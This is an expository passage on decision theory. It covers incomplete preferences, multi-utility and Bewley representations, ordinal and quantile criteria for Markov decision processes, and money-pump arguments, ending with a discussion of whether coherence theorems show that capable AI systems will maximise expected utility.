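Independence implies that whether p ≽ q depends only on the difference p − q. Suppose p ≽ q, and r and s are lotteries with r − s = p − q. By independence, mixing p and q equally with s preserves the preference, so ½p + ½s ≽ ½q + ½s. Since p + s = q + r, the left-hand mixture equals ½r + ½q. So ½r + ½q ≽ ½s + ½q, and removing q from both sides by independence gives r ≽ s.

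Independence also allows favourable differences to be shrunk or stretched, because mixing p and q with the same third lottery scales their difference without changing which is preferred. They can be added as well. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, then

½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½r ≽ ½q + ½s

By transitivity, the first mixture is at least as good as the last, and their difference is half the sum of the two original differences. A set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members is a convex cone, shaped like a wedge that starts at the origin and extends outwards forever. The continuity condition makes the cone closed, meaning it includes its boundary.

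Geometry does the rest. A closed convex cone is the intersection of half-spaces, each consisting of everything on one side of a flat surface through the origin. If a difference d lies outside the cone, some such surface separates it from the cone. Each half-space consists of the differences for which

u(x₁)d₁ + … + u(xₙ)dₙ ≥ 0

for some list of numbers u. When d = p − q, this inequality says that p has at least as high an average as q according to u, so each list is a utility function. A difference is in the cone exactly when it satisfies all the inequalities, which is the unanimity rule.

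If the agent's preferences were complete, either d or −d would be favourable for every difference d. The cone would then fill at least half the space, and one utility function would be enough. With a narrower cone, there are some differences d for which neither d nor −d is favourable, and these are the agent's gaps. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) uses closed convex cones to extend the approach to any set of outcomes, provided each lottery has finitely many possible results.

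The set U is not unique. Bob's set still represents the same preferences if we add the average of u₁ and u₂, because the average agrees whenever both of them do. The same is true if we multiply a function in the set by a positive number or add a constant to it. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same collection of functions. A set's collection contains every function that can be built by adding members together, multiplying them by non-negative numbers and adding constants, along with the limits of such functions.

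Some functions in U may give two options the same average even though the agent strictly prefers one of them. Bob prefers a 48 per cent chance of w to lottery P, because u₁ averages 0.48 for both, while u₂ averages 0.48 for the chance of w and 0.30 for P. A program that maximised only u₁ might therefore choose P even when the chance of w was available. Evren gives different continuity conditions under which every function in the set gives a strictly preferred option a higher average. If the agent can also randomise freely among its options, an option is then acceptable exactly when it maximises one of the functions. Evren compares the agent in Dubra and colleagues' theorem to a coalition that acts on unanimous preferences, and the agent in his own theorem to a person with several selves, any of whom might make the choice.

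### Gaps that come from uncertain beliefs

Truman Bewley applied the unanimity rule to probabilities. His starting point was Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. In a paper first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops completeness from the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. The agent in his theorem has one utility function u and a closed convex set Π of probability distributions, and prefers f to g exactly when

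E_π[u(f)] > E_π[u(g)] for every π in Π

Preferences remain complete for gambles with known probabilities, so all the gaps come from uncertain beliefs.

In the flooding example, where the chance of a flood lies between 30 and 70 per cent, the sea wall (worth 10 in a flood) has an expected value between 3 and 7, and the schools are worth 4. The worst-case rule that Gilboa and colleagues use would choose the schools, but Bewley's council has no preference. Bewley explains what the council does next by assuming inertia, which means that an agent abandons its current plan only for something it prefers. The council therefore builds whichever of the two it had already planned.

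Bewley used this theory to explain why people who disagree about the future seldom bet on it. If one person puts the chance of a flood at exactly 50 per cent and another puts it at 60, the first should be glad to sell the second a ticket that pays £1 in a flood for 55p. Someone whose probabilities range from 30 to 70 per cent will buy the ticket only below 30p and sell it only above 70p. She won't trade with a neighbour whose range is 50 to 80 per cent, because no price suits both of them.

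Like Mandler, Bewley rejects the argument that choices reveal complete preferences. He objects that if choice defines preference, people always do what they want, even when someone forces them with threats. In his view, a rational person's behaviour serves whatever preferences she has, so an arbitrary choice between unranked options is not irrational.

Bewley claims that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it, and one of his examples shows that inertia can leave someone with a worse plan. A person must decide how much to borrow against an uncertain future income. She ignores the small chance that someone will later offer her insurance. When the offer comes, buying is worse than her existing plan under some of her probabilities, so she declines. Had she considered the offer in advance, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure, which would have been better under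 every one of her probabilities. Inertia is therefore easier to defend when a person has planned for the options that may arise.

### Between full unanimity and completeness

An agent that requires every probability in a wide range to agree can end up with few preferences. The opposite rule is to count f as at least as good as g if even one probability in the set favours it. These preferences, called justifiable, are complete but can be intransitive. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a family of rules that includes both extremes. In these "generalised Bewley preferences", the agent has several sets of probabilities and counts f as at least as good as g when all the probabilities in at least one set favour it.

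Suppose estimates of the chance of a flood range from 30 to 60 per cent on one of the council's panels and from 40 to 70 per cent on another. The wall is then worth 3 to 6 by the first panel's estimates and 4 to 7 by the second's. The table compares the wall with schools of three different values. The two extreme rules use the whole range from 30 to 70 per cent.

| Value of the schools | Every probability must agree | One whole panel must agree | One probability is enough |
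|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | gap | wall preferred | tie |
| 5 | gap | gap | tie |
| 6.5 | gap | schools preferred | tie |

The last column shows how justifiable preferences violate transitivity. The wall ties with schools worth 3.5 and with schools worth 6.5, although the council clearly prefers schools worth 6.5 to schools worth 3.5. The panel rule avoids this violation here, but not always. If the panels' ranges were 30 to 40 and 60 to 70 per cent, one panel would favour schools worth 5 and the other would favour the wall, so the council would record a tie. It would also record a tie between the wall and schools worth 4.5.

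Nakamura and Yanagita work out how to repair each fault. They pair the panel rule with its mirror image, which requires at least one probability in every panel to agree. If the agent accepts any comparison that satisfies either rule, its preferences are complete, and the gap at 5 in the example with overlapping panels becomes a tie. If the agent accepts only comparisons that satisfy both rules, its preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity, which rules out ranking a worse certain result above a better one by way of some uncertain option. The troublesome ties in the example with separate panels then become gaps.

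To satisfy both conditions, the agent can average the margins from the two rules. For the overlapping panels, the higher of the two most cautious estimates of the wall's value (3 and 4) is 4, and the lower of the two most generous (6 and 7) is 6. The average is 5, so the council prefers the wall to schools worth less than 5, and prefers schools worth more than 5 to the wall. An agent with many probabilities can therefore have complete preferences, but this depends on a particular way of combining the probabilities, and the agent's uncertainty doesn't determine which way to use.

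### Gaps in beliefs and values together

An agent may be unsure both how likely an event is and how much an outcome matters. The natural approach is to give the agent a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution p and a utility function u. The geometric proof does not apply directly, because it requires a convex set, which contains the average of any two of its members, and the average of two such pairs is usually not a pair.

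Say Bob considers two pairs. In the first, the chance of a windy day is 30 per cent and result y is worth 0.4. In the second, the chance is 70 per cent and y is worth 0.7. To average them, multiply each state's probability by the utility of y in that state:

| | Windy | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Second pair | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.305 | 0.245 |

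The average chance of wind is 50 per cent. Dividing by 0.5 gives y a utility of 0.61 on windy days and 0.49 on calm ones. In the averaged pair, the value of y depends on the weather, though it did not in either original pair.

Nau solves this by allowing such functions at first. He assumes finitely many states and consequences, and writes v(s, c) for the contribution of consequence c in state s. Preferences that satisfy the usual axioms without completeness correspond to a closed convex set of these functions. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high a value as the second. The proof uses the same cone of favourable differences.

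The standard axiom for separating beliefs from values requires, roughly, that if an agent prefers one fixed lottery to another given some event, it has the same preference given any other event. For complete preferences, this yields a single probability distribution and a single utility function, but Nau proves that for incomplete ones it guarantees only that at least one function in the set separates into a probability and a utility, v(s, c) = p(s)u(c). He needs a stronger axiom to represent the preferences using only functions that separate this way. Even then, he warns, the separation is partly a convention. A person who cares more about outcomes on windy days may choose exactly as she would if she considered wind more likely, so her choices can't show which is true.

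### Measuring the size of a gap

Karni and Vierø measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are by finding where its indecision begins and ends. For beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known odds. If a person prefers the bet when the lottery's chance of winning is below 30 per cent, prefers the lottery when it is above 70 per cent, and is undecided in between, the incompleteness of her beliefs about the event is 0.4. When a set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities represent her preferences, this number equals the width of her range of probabilities for the event. It doesn't depend on the prizes or on her attitude to risk.

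Karni and Vierø measure the incompleteness of a person's tastes by comparing a lottery with sums of money for certain. For example, a person might be unsure whether her utility from an amount of money m is m or √m. By the first function, an even chance of £100 or nothing is worth £50 for certain. By the second, it is worth £25, since ½ × √100 = 5 = √25. She is undecided between the lottery and any certain sum from £25 to £50, so the incompleteness of her tastes at this lottery is the width of that range, £25. Karni and Vierø show that, for small risks, this measure is proportional to the largest difference in risk aversion among her utility functions.

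A bet that pays £100 if there is a flood involves both kinds of indecision. If the probability of a flood is 30 per cent and the utility of £m is √m, the bet is worth £9, because 0.3 × √100 = 3 = √9. If the probability is 70 per cent and the utility is m, it is worth £70. The overall measure of incompleteness is the difference, £61. Doubling the prize doubles this measure to £122 but leaves the incompleteness of her beliefs at 0.4.

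In a simple model of investment, Karni and Vierø show that an investor whose preferences are more incomplete by these measures is less predictable and slower to change her holdings when prices change. They also design payment schemes that give people an incentive to report their ranges truthfully, which experimenters could use to look for gaps in the laboratory.

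## The case that order without a scale is enough

A third position keeps completeness and gives up the numerical scale. Suppose inspectors grade a repair robot's work each day as bad, fair or good. Policy 1 always earns "fair", and policy 2 earns "bad" or "good" with equal probability. To average the grades, a programmer must first turn them into numbers, and any three increasing numbers preserve the order.

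| Numbers for bad, fair and good | Average for policy 1 | Average for policy 2 | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | policy 2 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | policy 1 |

The grades give no reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other, so the programmer's arbitrary choice decides which policy the robot follows.

A defender of expected utility can answer that the inspectors' preferences between gambles would determine the numbers, but this works only if the inspectors have such preferences and someone can find them out. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, argues that engineers can often estimate probabilities from experiments but have no comparable way to set rewards. Some rewards, such as levels of risk, may not be quantities at all.

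The problem also affects agents that act over time. In Weng's example, an agent can take a small reward and stay where it is, or take a big reward with a 50% chance of moving to a second state, where it earns nothing for one step and then returns. The discount factor is 0.5. If the big, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0, always taking the big one is worth 3.2 and always taking the small one is worth 2. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0, the values are 16 and 18, so the small reward becomes the better choice.

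If there are only two levels, such as failure and success, and the agent receives one of them at every step, any two numbers in the right order lead to the same best policy.

### Dynamic programming without numbers

Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the last decision. The Bellman recursion does this with sums of rewards. In 1974, L. G. Mitten described a version for decisions with a finite number of stages, in which the decision maker has only a preference order over outcomes. A year later, M. J. Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* extended the idea to processes that never end. He showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) is optimal. He also showed that policy improvement, the standard method of repeatedly revising a policy, still leads to better policies.

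Mitten's method needs a separate set of preferences for each state. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider this unrealistic for systems that learn from human judgements, because people usually compare whole courses of events, or stretches of them. Their Direct Preference Process therefore has a single preference relation, and consists of:

- a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions
- a fixed number of steps, T
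- an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation
- a weak preference relation on lotteries over complete courses of events

For a language model, the observations are the user's messages, the actions are the model's replies, and a course of events is a conversation. The next observation may depend on the whole history, as a user's next question may depend on the whole conversation, whereas the next state in an MDP depends only on the current state and action. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as any other policy's.

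A complete and transitive ranking does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In a counterexample from Colaço Carr and colleagues, an agent acts twice, each time pressing a button or leaving it alone, and a coin toss follows each action. Fewer presses rank higher, unless it is certain that the agent first left the button alone and then saw heads, in which case more presses rank higher. The best policy from the start is never to press, but once the agent has left the button alone and seen heads, pressing is best, so no policy is best at both points.

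The missing condition is consistency. It requires that if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1,

pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

This is one half of the independence axiom. The other half is the converse, that a preference between the mixtures carries over to A and B. Under consistency alone, mixing in C may turn a strict preference into a tie but may not reverse it. The button ranking violates consistency because mixing in some courses of events that begin with tails reverses the preference for pressing after heads.

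Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the ranking of lotteries over possible courses of events is complete, transitive and consistent. At least one optimal policy never randomises. They also give a test for optimality that generalises the Bellman equation. Let D(h) be the lottery that results from following a policy after history h, and D(h·a) the lottery that results from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The policy is optimal if

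D(h) ≽ D(h·a)

for every action a and every possible history h that ends before the last step. In other words, the agent can never do better by departing from the policy once and then returning to it.

The proof works backwards from the last step. At that step, each available action leads to some lottery, and a complete ranking of finitely many lotteries has a best one, so the agent takes the action that leads to it. One step earlier, each action leads by chance to histories whose best continuations have already been found. Consistency ensures that replacing each continuation with a better one cannot make the whole lottery worse, so the agent can again pick the best action. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first.

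When a reward function does express the ranking, the test reduces to the Bellman equation, with whole histories in place of states. Adding and averaging numbers is therefore a special case of a method that needs only comparisons. But using numbers can save a great deal of computation. With ten observations and four actions, the number of histories grows fortyfold at every step and passes a billion after five, whereas an ordinary MDP with ten states needs only ten values. The theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but not that it can be found efficiently.

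### A goal that no reward expresses

The theorem covers goals that violate the axioms of expected utility. One of the examples concerns "unacceptable risk". Imagine a company that wants its delivery drone to deliver as many parcels as possible but considers any chance of a crash unacceptable. It scores a plan by the average number of parcels if the plan cannot lead to a crash, and by −eᵖ if the probability of a crash is p, with p above 0. (Any negative multiple of eᵖ would do if it puts every risky plan below every safe one.)

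| Plan | Chance of a crash | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver 10 parcels | 0 | 10 |
| Deliver 2 parcels | 0 | 2 |
| 99 per cent chance of 10 parcels, otherwise crash | 1 per cent | −1.01 |
| 99 per cent chance of 2 parcels, otherwise crash | 1 per cent | −1.01 |

The company prefers 10 parcels to 2, but the preference disappears when both options carry the same small chance of a crash, which violates independence. The ranking also violates continuity. Even a tiny chance of a crash makes a gamble on 10 parcels worse than 2 parcels for certain, so no gamble between 10 parcels and a crash is exactly as good as the 2 parcels. By the expected utility theorem, no reward function can express this ranking.

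Yet the ranking is consistent, since mixing can only create ties, so an optimal policy exists. If the drone can avoid all risk, it delivers as many parcels as it safely can. If it can't, it minimises the chance of a crash. All policies with that minimum risk then tie at the start, however few parcels they deliver. But an optimal policy must also be best after every later history, so once the danger has passed the drone must still deliver as many parcels as it safely can.

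A second example is a ranking with strict priorities, such as that of a hospital that compares costs only when the risks of death are equal. This ranking fully satisfies independence but violates continuity, so again there is an optimal policy but no reward function that represents the ranking.

In any one finite environment, a large enough penalty for crashing would make the drone behave in the same way, but the penalty has to grow as the risks shrink. If a risky route delivers eight more parcels on average and has a one in a thousand chance of a crash, the drone will avoid it only if the penalty is worth more than 8,000 parcels. At one in a million, the penalty must exceed 8 million parcels. The company can use the same ranking in every environment, without having to adjust a penalty to the risks.

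### Which results still need completeness

The definition of a Direct Preference Process allows any preference relation, including one that leaves some pairs unranked. But all the guarantees that Colaço Carr and colleagues prove assume that the relation is complete and transitive.

| Result | What else the ranking must satisfy |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy exists, and the one-step test identifies it | Consistency, for lotteries over possible courses of events |
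| After each history, all optimal policies choose from the same set of best actions | The same |
| An agent with limited memory can act optimally exactly when, for any histories of equal length that it cannot tell apart, some action is best after all of them | The same |
| An agent with limited memory can act optimally if it remembers everything that affects the next observation and can update its memory step by step | Consistency, for a ranking that depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation it remembers |
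| A numerical reward for each remembered situation and action expresses the ranking | Independence and continuity, for a ranking of the same kind |

Like the Bellman recursion, the proof requires complete preferences so that a best action can be picked at each step. The theory therefore removes the need for a numerical scale, but it does not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

The theorem also requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, not just of the outcomes themselves. The inspectors' grades rank bad, fair and good, but they don't rank the lotteries over them, including those that policies 1 and 2 produce. In the drone example, the company ranked the lotteries by averaging numbers of parcels, but a defender of pure order has to rank them some other way.

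### Reference points

In an MDP with ordinal rewards, each step earns a grade, such as bad, fair or good. Weng first describes a sequence of steps by how many of each grade it earns, with later grades discounted if the designer wishes. One policy is clearly better than another if, for every grade, it earns that grade or higher at least as often, and for some grade more often. This comparison needs no numerical values for the grades, but it leaves many pairs of policies unranked. For example, it can't rank policies 1 and 2, because policy 1 earns "fair" or higher more often and policy 2 earns "good" more often.

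A strict order of priority would fill the gaps by comparing the number of "good" grades first and using the number of "fair" grades only to break ties. Weng rejects it because a single "good" would then outweigh a hundred "fairs". He proposes three axioms: the ranking of counts is complete and transitive, adding the same grade to both sides does not change a preference, and enough repetitions of any advantage outweigh any disadvantage. He proves that these axioms, though they sound purely ordinal, are equivalent to giving each grade a number and adding the numbers up, so they reintroduce the scale.

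Weng keeps the numbers but interprets each grade's number as the share of a reference population of grades at or below it. The designer chooses this population, which could be the results of the current policy. A policy's score is then the probability that a grade drawn from its results is at least as good as one drawn from the reference population.

| Reference population | Numbers for bad, fair and good | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
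|---|---|---|---|
| 50% bad, 10% fair, 40% good | 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 10% bad, 60% fair, 30% good | 0.1, 0.7, 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

The preferred policy changes with the reference point, just as it changed with the labels. A follow-up paper by Weng, *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), concedes that the method moves the difficulty from choosing numbers to choosing a reference point. This helps because a designer can give a reason for comparing a robot with last year's robot, but may have none for assigning "fair" a value of 2.

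### Counting wins in game search

An agent can also do without a scale by comparing the available actions with each other. Monte Carlo tree search, a common planning method for games, simulates many continuations of a position and usually rates each move by the average score that follows it. Averaging can make a program too cautious. In a platform game, jumping over a gap usually brings progress but sometimes kills the character. If the programmer has given death a very low score, a few deaths can pull the average for jumping below the average for standing still.

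Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace the average of a move's simulated results with the Borda score, which comes from voting theory. A move's Borda score is the probability that one of its simulated results beats a result of another available move, averaged over the other moves, with ties counting half. For example, if three simulations of one move score 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and three of another score 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25, the first move has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3. But the second wins six of the nine possible pairings, so ordinal search ranks it higher.

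They tested the method on seven video games with four budgets, from 250 to 10,000 calls to the game simulator. For each of these 28 settings, they tried 36 parameter combinations per search method, played 40 games with each, and compared the best results. Among six programs, ordinal search had an average rank of 1.9, compared with 3.1 for ordinary tree search and 3 for YOLOBOT, a specialised program that had won several competitions. With 10,000 calls, ordinal search won 87.5 per cent of its games of *Chase*, against 80 per cent for ordinary search. In *Whackamole*, both won every game, but ordinal search scored 72.5 points on average against 44.4. Ordinal search did worse in *Boulderchase*, winning 62.5 per cent against 75.

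The comparison favours ordinal search by allowing both methods the same number of simulator calls, even though Borda scores took 3 to 20 times as long to compute as averages. Ordinary search also relied on one particular conversion of wins, losses and points into numbers, and Joppen and Fürnkranz accept that another might have worked better. Their result shows that a program can play well without meaningful distances between scores, but it is weaker evidence that such distances are useless when they exist.

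Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz later tested the programs on three of the games, limiting them by clock time and adding random noise to the rewards (*Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, 2019). At the highest noise level, ordinary search won almost no games. Ordinal search scored fewer points but still won most of the time, although it did poorly in *Zelda*, where the player must find a key worth a single point.

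### Medians and other quantiles

A median depends only on order, so an agent can rank policies by their median results. When results come in grades, there may be two medians. The lower median is the worst grade for which the chance of that grade or a worse one is at least half. The upper median is the best grade for which the chance of that grade or a better one is at least half. Both medians are "fair" for Policy 1, while Policy 2 has a lower median of "bad" and an upper median of "good".

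| Rule | Policy 1 against policy 2, with labels 0, 1, 3 | With labels 0, 2, 3 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 against 1.5 | 2 against 1.5 | depends on the labels |
| Lower median | 1 against 0 | 2 against 0 | policy 1 |
| Upper median | 1 against 3 | 2 against 3 | policy 2 |

Relabelling no longer matters, but the two medians rank the policies differently, and the policies tie on Borda score because each beats the other half the time. The order of the grades does not determine which of these rules to use, so a designer who gives up the scale still has to choose one, and here that choice decides the policy.

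*Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) allows any quantile in place of the median. A policy must reach or exceed its upper τ-quantile with probability at least 1 − τ, which is 99 per cent when τ = 0.01. Companies already use such measures. Amazon has reported optimising the 99.9 per cent quantile for its cloud services so that nearly all customers, not just the average one, get good service.

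To find the best policy by this criterion, a program can search for the highest target that it can reach often enough:

1. Pick a target result.
2. Give a reward of 1 to every ending at least as good as the target and 0 to the rest, and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. The value of the best policy is its probability of reaching the target.
3. If that probability is at least 1 − τ, try a higher target. Otherwise try a lower one.
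4. Stop at the highest target that passes, and use the policy found for it.

The program does use numbers in the second step, but there are only two levels, so any numbers that keep their order rank the policies the same way. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) halves the range of targets each round, so a thousand possible results take about ten rounds. If the value of a course of events builds up along the way, the policy must depend on the total so far as well as the current state, because the total affects which action is most likely to reach the target.

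When the probabilities are unknown, the program can learn the policy and the target together. Gilbert and Weng adjust the target much more slowly than the policy, so the target seems almost fixed while the policy improves. They tried this on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, with τ = 0.3. Over 10 million learning steps, the target settled near the fourth-lowest result, which the best policy reached about 70 per cent of the time.

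### What a quantile ignores

A quantile does not depend on how good or bad the results on either side of it are. A 51 per cent chance of "good" has the same median whether the other 49 per cent is "fair" or "bad", although the policy with "fair" is plainly better. The search above does not distinguish the two policies either, because both reach the target "good" equally often. A median agent also prefers a 51 per cent chance of "good" and a 49 per cent chance of "bad" to a certain "fair", even if "bad" means that the robot is beyond repair.

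A lower quantile gives more protection. With τ = 0.01, the agent avoids any policy with more than a 1 per cent chance of "bad" when it can. It also ignores what happens in the worst 1 per cent of cases, and it gives up any chance of a better result if taking that chance would lower the quantile. One advantage of this insensitivity is that a few extreme or badly measured results cannot change the choice.

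### Plans that stop being best

Quantile rankings also violate consistency, so the existence theorem for Direct Preference Processes does not cover them. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a storm will ruin the robot's work today, whatever the robot does. If there is no storm, the robot can make a standard repair, which is certain to give a "fair" result, or a risky one, which has a 60 per cent chance of a "good" result and a 40 per cent chance of a "bad" one.

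| | Standard repair | Risky repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the weather is known | 70% fair, 30% bad: median "fair" | 42% good, 58% bad: median "bad" |
| After the storm has stayed away | 100% fair: median "fair" | 60% good, 40% bad: median "good" |

In the morning, the standard repair is the best plan. Once the danger of the storm has passed, the risky repair has the better median, although the robot has learned nothing about either repair. An agent that maximises expected utility would not switch plans, because the storm contributes the same amount to the value of both.

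Gilbert and Weng describe three responses from decision theory. The agent can choose afresh at each step, even if the resulting sequence is not the best as judged from the start. It can choose a plan at the start and keep to it, which theorists call resolute choice. Or it can pick a compromise plan that does reasonably well as judged from every point along the way. Gilbert and Weng adopt resolute choice because choosing afresh can lead to a sequence of decisions worse than another the agent could have made.

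A program that found its policy by the target method can keep to its plan fairly easily. In the morning, "fair" is the highest target that the robot can reach at least half the time. If the storm stays away and the robot keeps that target, the standard repair is certain to reach it and the risky one has only a 60 per cent chance, so the robot has no reason to switch unless it works out a new target. The drawback is that two robots facing the same repair, with the same ranking of results and the same chances, may choose differently because one of them began its day under threat of a storm.

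## Can an agent with preferential gaps be led into a loss?

An agent whose preferences have gaps can also lose out over a series of choices. It may take either of two options it finds incomparable, and two such choices can leave it with less than it could have had without giving anything up.

Suppose a law graduate who plays the clarinet has a job offer from a law firm (A). She has no preference between it and a place in an orchestra (B), and would still have none if the legal salary rose or fell by £100 a year. She prefers the law job with £100 more (A+) to A, and A to the law job with £100 less (A−). A recruiter controls all the jobs and tells her in advance every swap he will offer.

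```
Souring tree                      Sweetening tree

keep A --------------> A          keep A --------------> A
swap A for B                      swap A for B
    keep B ----------> B              keep B ----------> B
    swap B for A− ---> A−             swap B for A+ ---> A+
```

In the souring tree, her preferences allow her to accept or refuse the swap at each step. She loses only if she swaps twice, because she then has A− when she could have kept A. If she tosses a fair coin at each step, this happens one time in four.

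In the sweetening tree, she loses if she keeps A, because two swaps would have brought her A+. If she decides by coin toss, she keeps A half the time. Her preferences don't require her to accept or refuse any single offer, but she prefers the plan of swapping twice to the plan of keeping A. Ending with B is not a loss in either tree, because she doesn't prefer any of the law jobs to B.

If she were indifferent between A and B, foresight alone would protect her. She would prefer B to A−, so she would refuse the second swap in the souring tree. She would also prefer A+ to B, so in the sweetening tree she would know that the first swap leads to A+.

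Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. Cyclic preferences allow a forcing pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the recruiter offers to exchange its A for A−, then for B, then for C, stopping if it accepts. It would accept C at the last offer, so at the second it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first it is therefore choosing between A− and B, and if the pay cut is small enough it takes A−. It has paid £100 for a job it already had. The souring tree is not a forcing pump for the law graduate. It is also a poor scheme for the recruiter, because she may simply exchange A for B.

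### Gustafsson's money pump for completeness

Gustafsson builds a forcing pump for gaps in two stages. The first shows that a rational agent keeps A at the start of the souring tree, and it rests on four premises:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
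- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

The first premise implies that swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational. By the second, one of the swaps must be irrational, unless the preferences themselves are. The second swap is not irrational, because A is no longer available by then and the agent does not prefer B to A−. The first swap is therefore irrational, and by the last premise it is irrational even if the agent would have stopped at B. So the agent should keep A.

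In the second stage, the recruiter exploits this caution. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. So the law graduate has no preference between A and B−, the orchestra place with slightly lower pay, or between B and A−−, the law job with two pay cuts. She holds A, and the recruiter makes her up to four offers for it, stopping when she accepts one. She works out her answers by reasoning backwards from the last offer.

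| Offer | What refusing leads to | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: B− | A | Either, because A and B− are incomparable |
| Third: B | A or B− | Accept, because refusing might bring B−, which is worse than B, and can't bring anything she prefers to B |
| Second: A−− | B | Either, because A−− and B are incomparable |
| First: A− | A−− or B | Accept, because refusing might bring A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't bring anything she prefers to A− |

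She accepts the first offer and ends with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers. If her gaps persist when the differences in pay are larger, the recruiter can add earlier offers to the series until she pays a large sum at the start.

Two further premises complete the argument. The first is that the agent can predict its own later choices, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. The second is that if a set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, however unlikely, those preferences are irrational everywhere. Gustafsson adds that completeness is less demanding than it seems. A person needs only a way to reach an opinion on any pair of options when needed, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

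Some philosophers reject the premise about paying for what one could have kept, and accept that an agent facing incomparable options can knowingly finish worse off without being less rational. It is more common to reject separability, because the pump depends on it at the fourth offer. By then the law graduate has refused B. If that gives her a reason not to accept B−, she can safely refuse the third offer as well, and she no longer needs to pay to get out at the start.

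### Transitivity depends on completeness

The usual money pump for transitivity also needs completeness, as Gustafsson argued in 2016. Suppose an agent considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but does not consider A at least as good as C. If its preferences are complete, it must prefer C to A, which creates a cycle. Small pay cuts can turn any ties in the cycle into strict preferences, and the recruiter can then use the pump for cyclic preferences.

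If gaps are permissible, the agent may instead find A and C incomparable. It can then refuse C at the last offer, so the recruiter can't count on it to accept, and all the earlier answers followed from that acceptance.

Even if an agent's preferences are incomplete, a money pump can exploit any cycle of weak preferences that contains at least one strict preference. Economists call an agent without such cycles Suzumura consistent, after Kotaro Suzumura, who proposed the condition in 1976. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality requires no more than this. An agent meets the condition exactly when filling the gaps in its preferences could produce a complete and transitive ranking. So even if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps still limit which gaps an agent can have.

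### Is there a coherence theorem?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. They conclude that a very capable AI system would maximise expected utility, because it would avoid such strategies.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that these writers cite and concluded that none of them proves the claim.

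| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility | Any link between violating the axioms and suffering a loss |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
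| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

Thornley also examined a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro that seems to be the origin of the claim. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, but he overlooked completeness and so treated every transitive ranking as a total order.

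Gustafsson's book appeals to losses to argue for each of the axioms, although its argument for continuity is not quite a money pump. But his conclusions depend on premises such as separability, which an opponent can deny without contradicting any theorem. His conclusions are also about what rationality requires, so a prediction about advanced AI systems needs the further assumption that they will satisfy those premises. Thornley doubts that they will, because an agent that violates separability can keep its preferential gaps and avoid the losses.

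### Choice rules in the two trees

Whether the law graduate loses anything depends on how she chooses when her preferences are silent.

In the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed that such an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. His example was an agent that keeps mushroom pizza when offered anchovy, and keeps anchovy when offered mushroom. This rule works in the souring tree, because the law graduate refuses B and keeps A. In the sweetening tree she also refuses B, so she never gets the chance to take A+.

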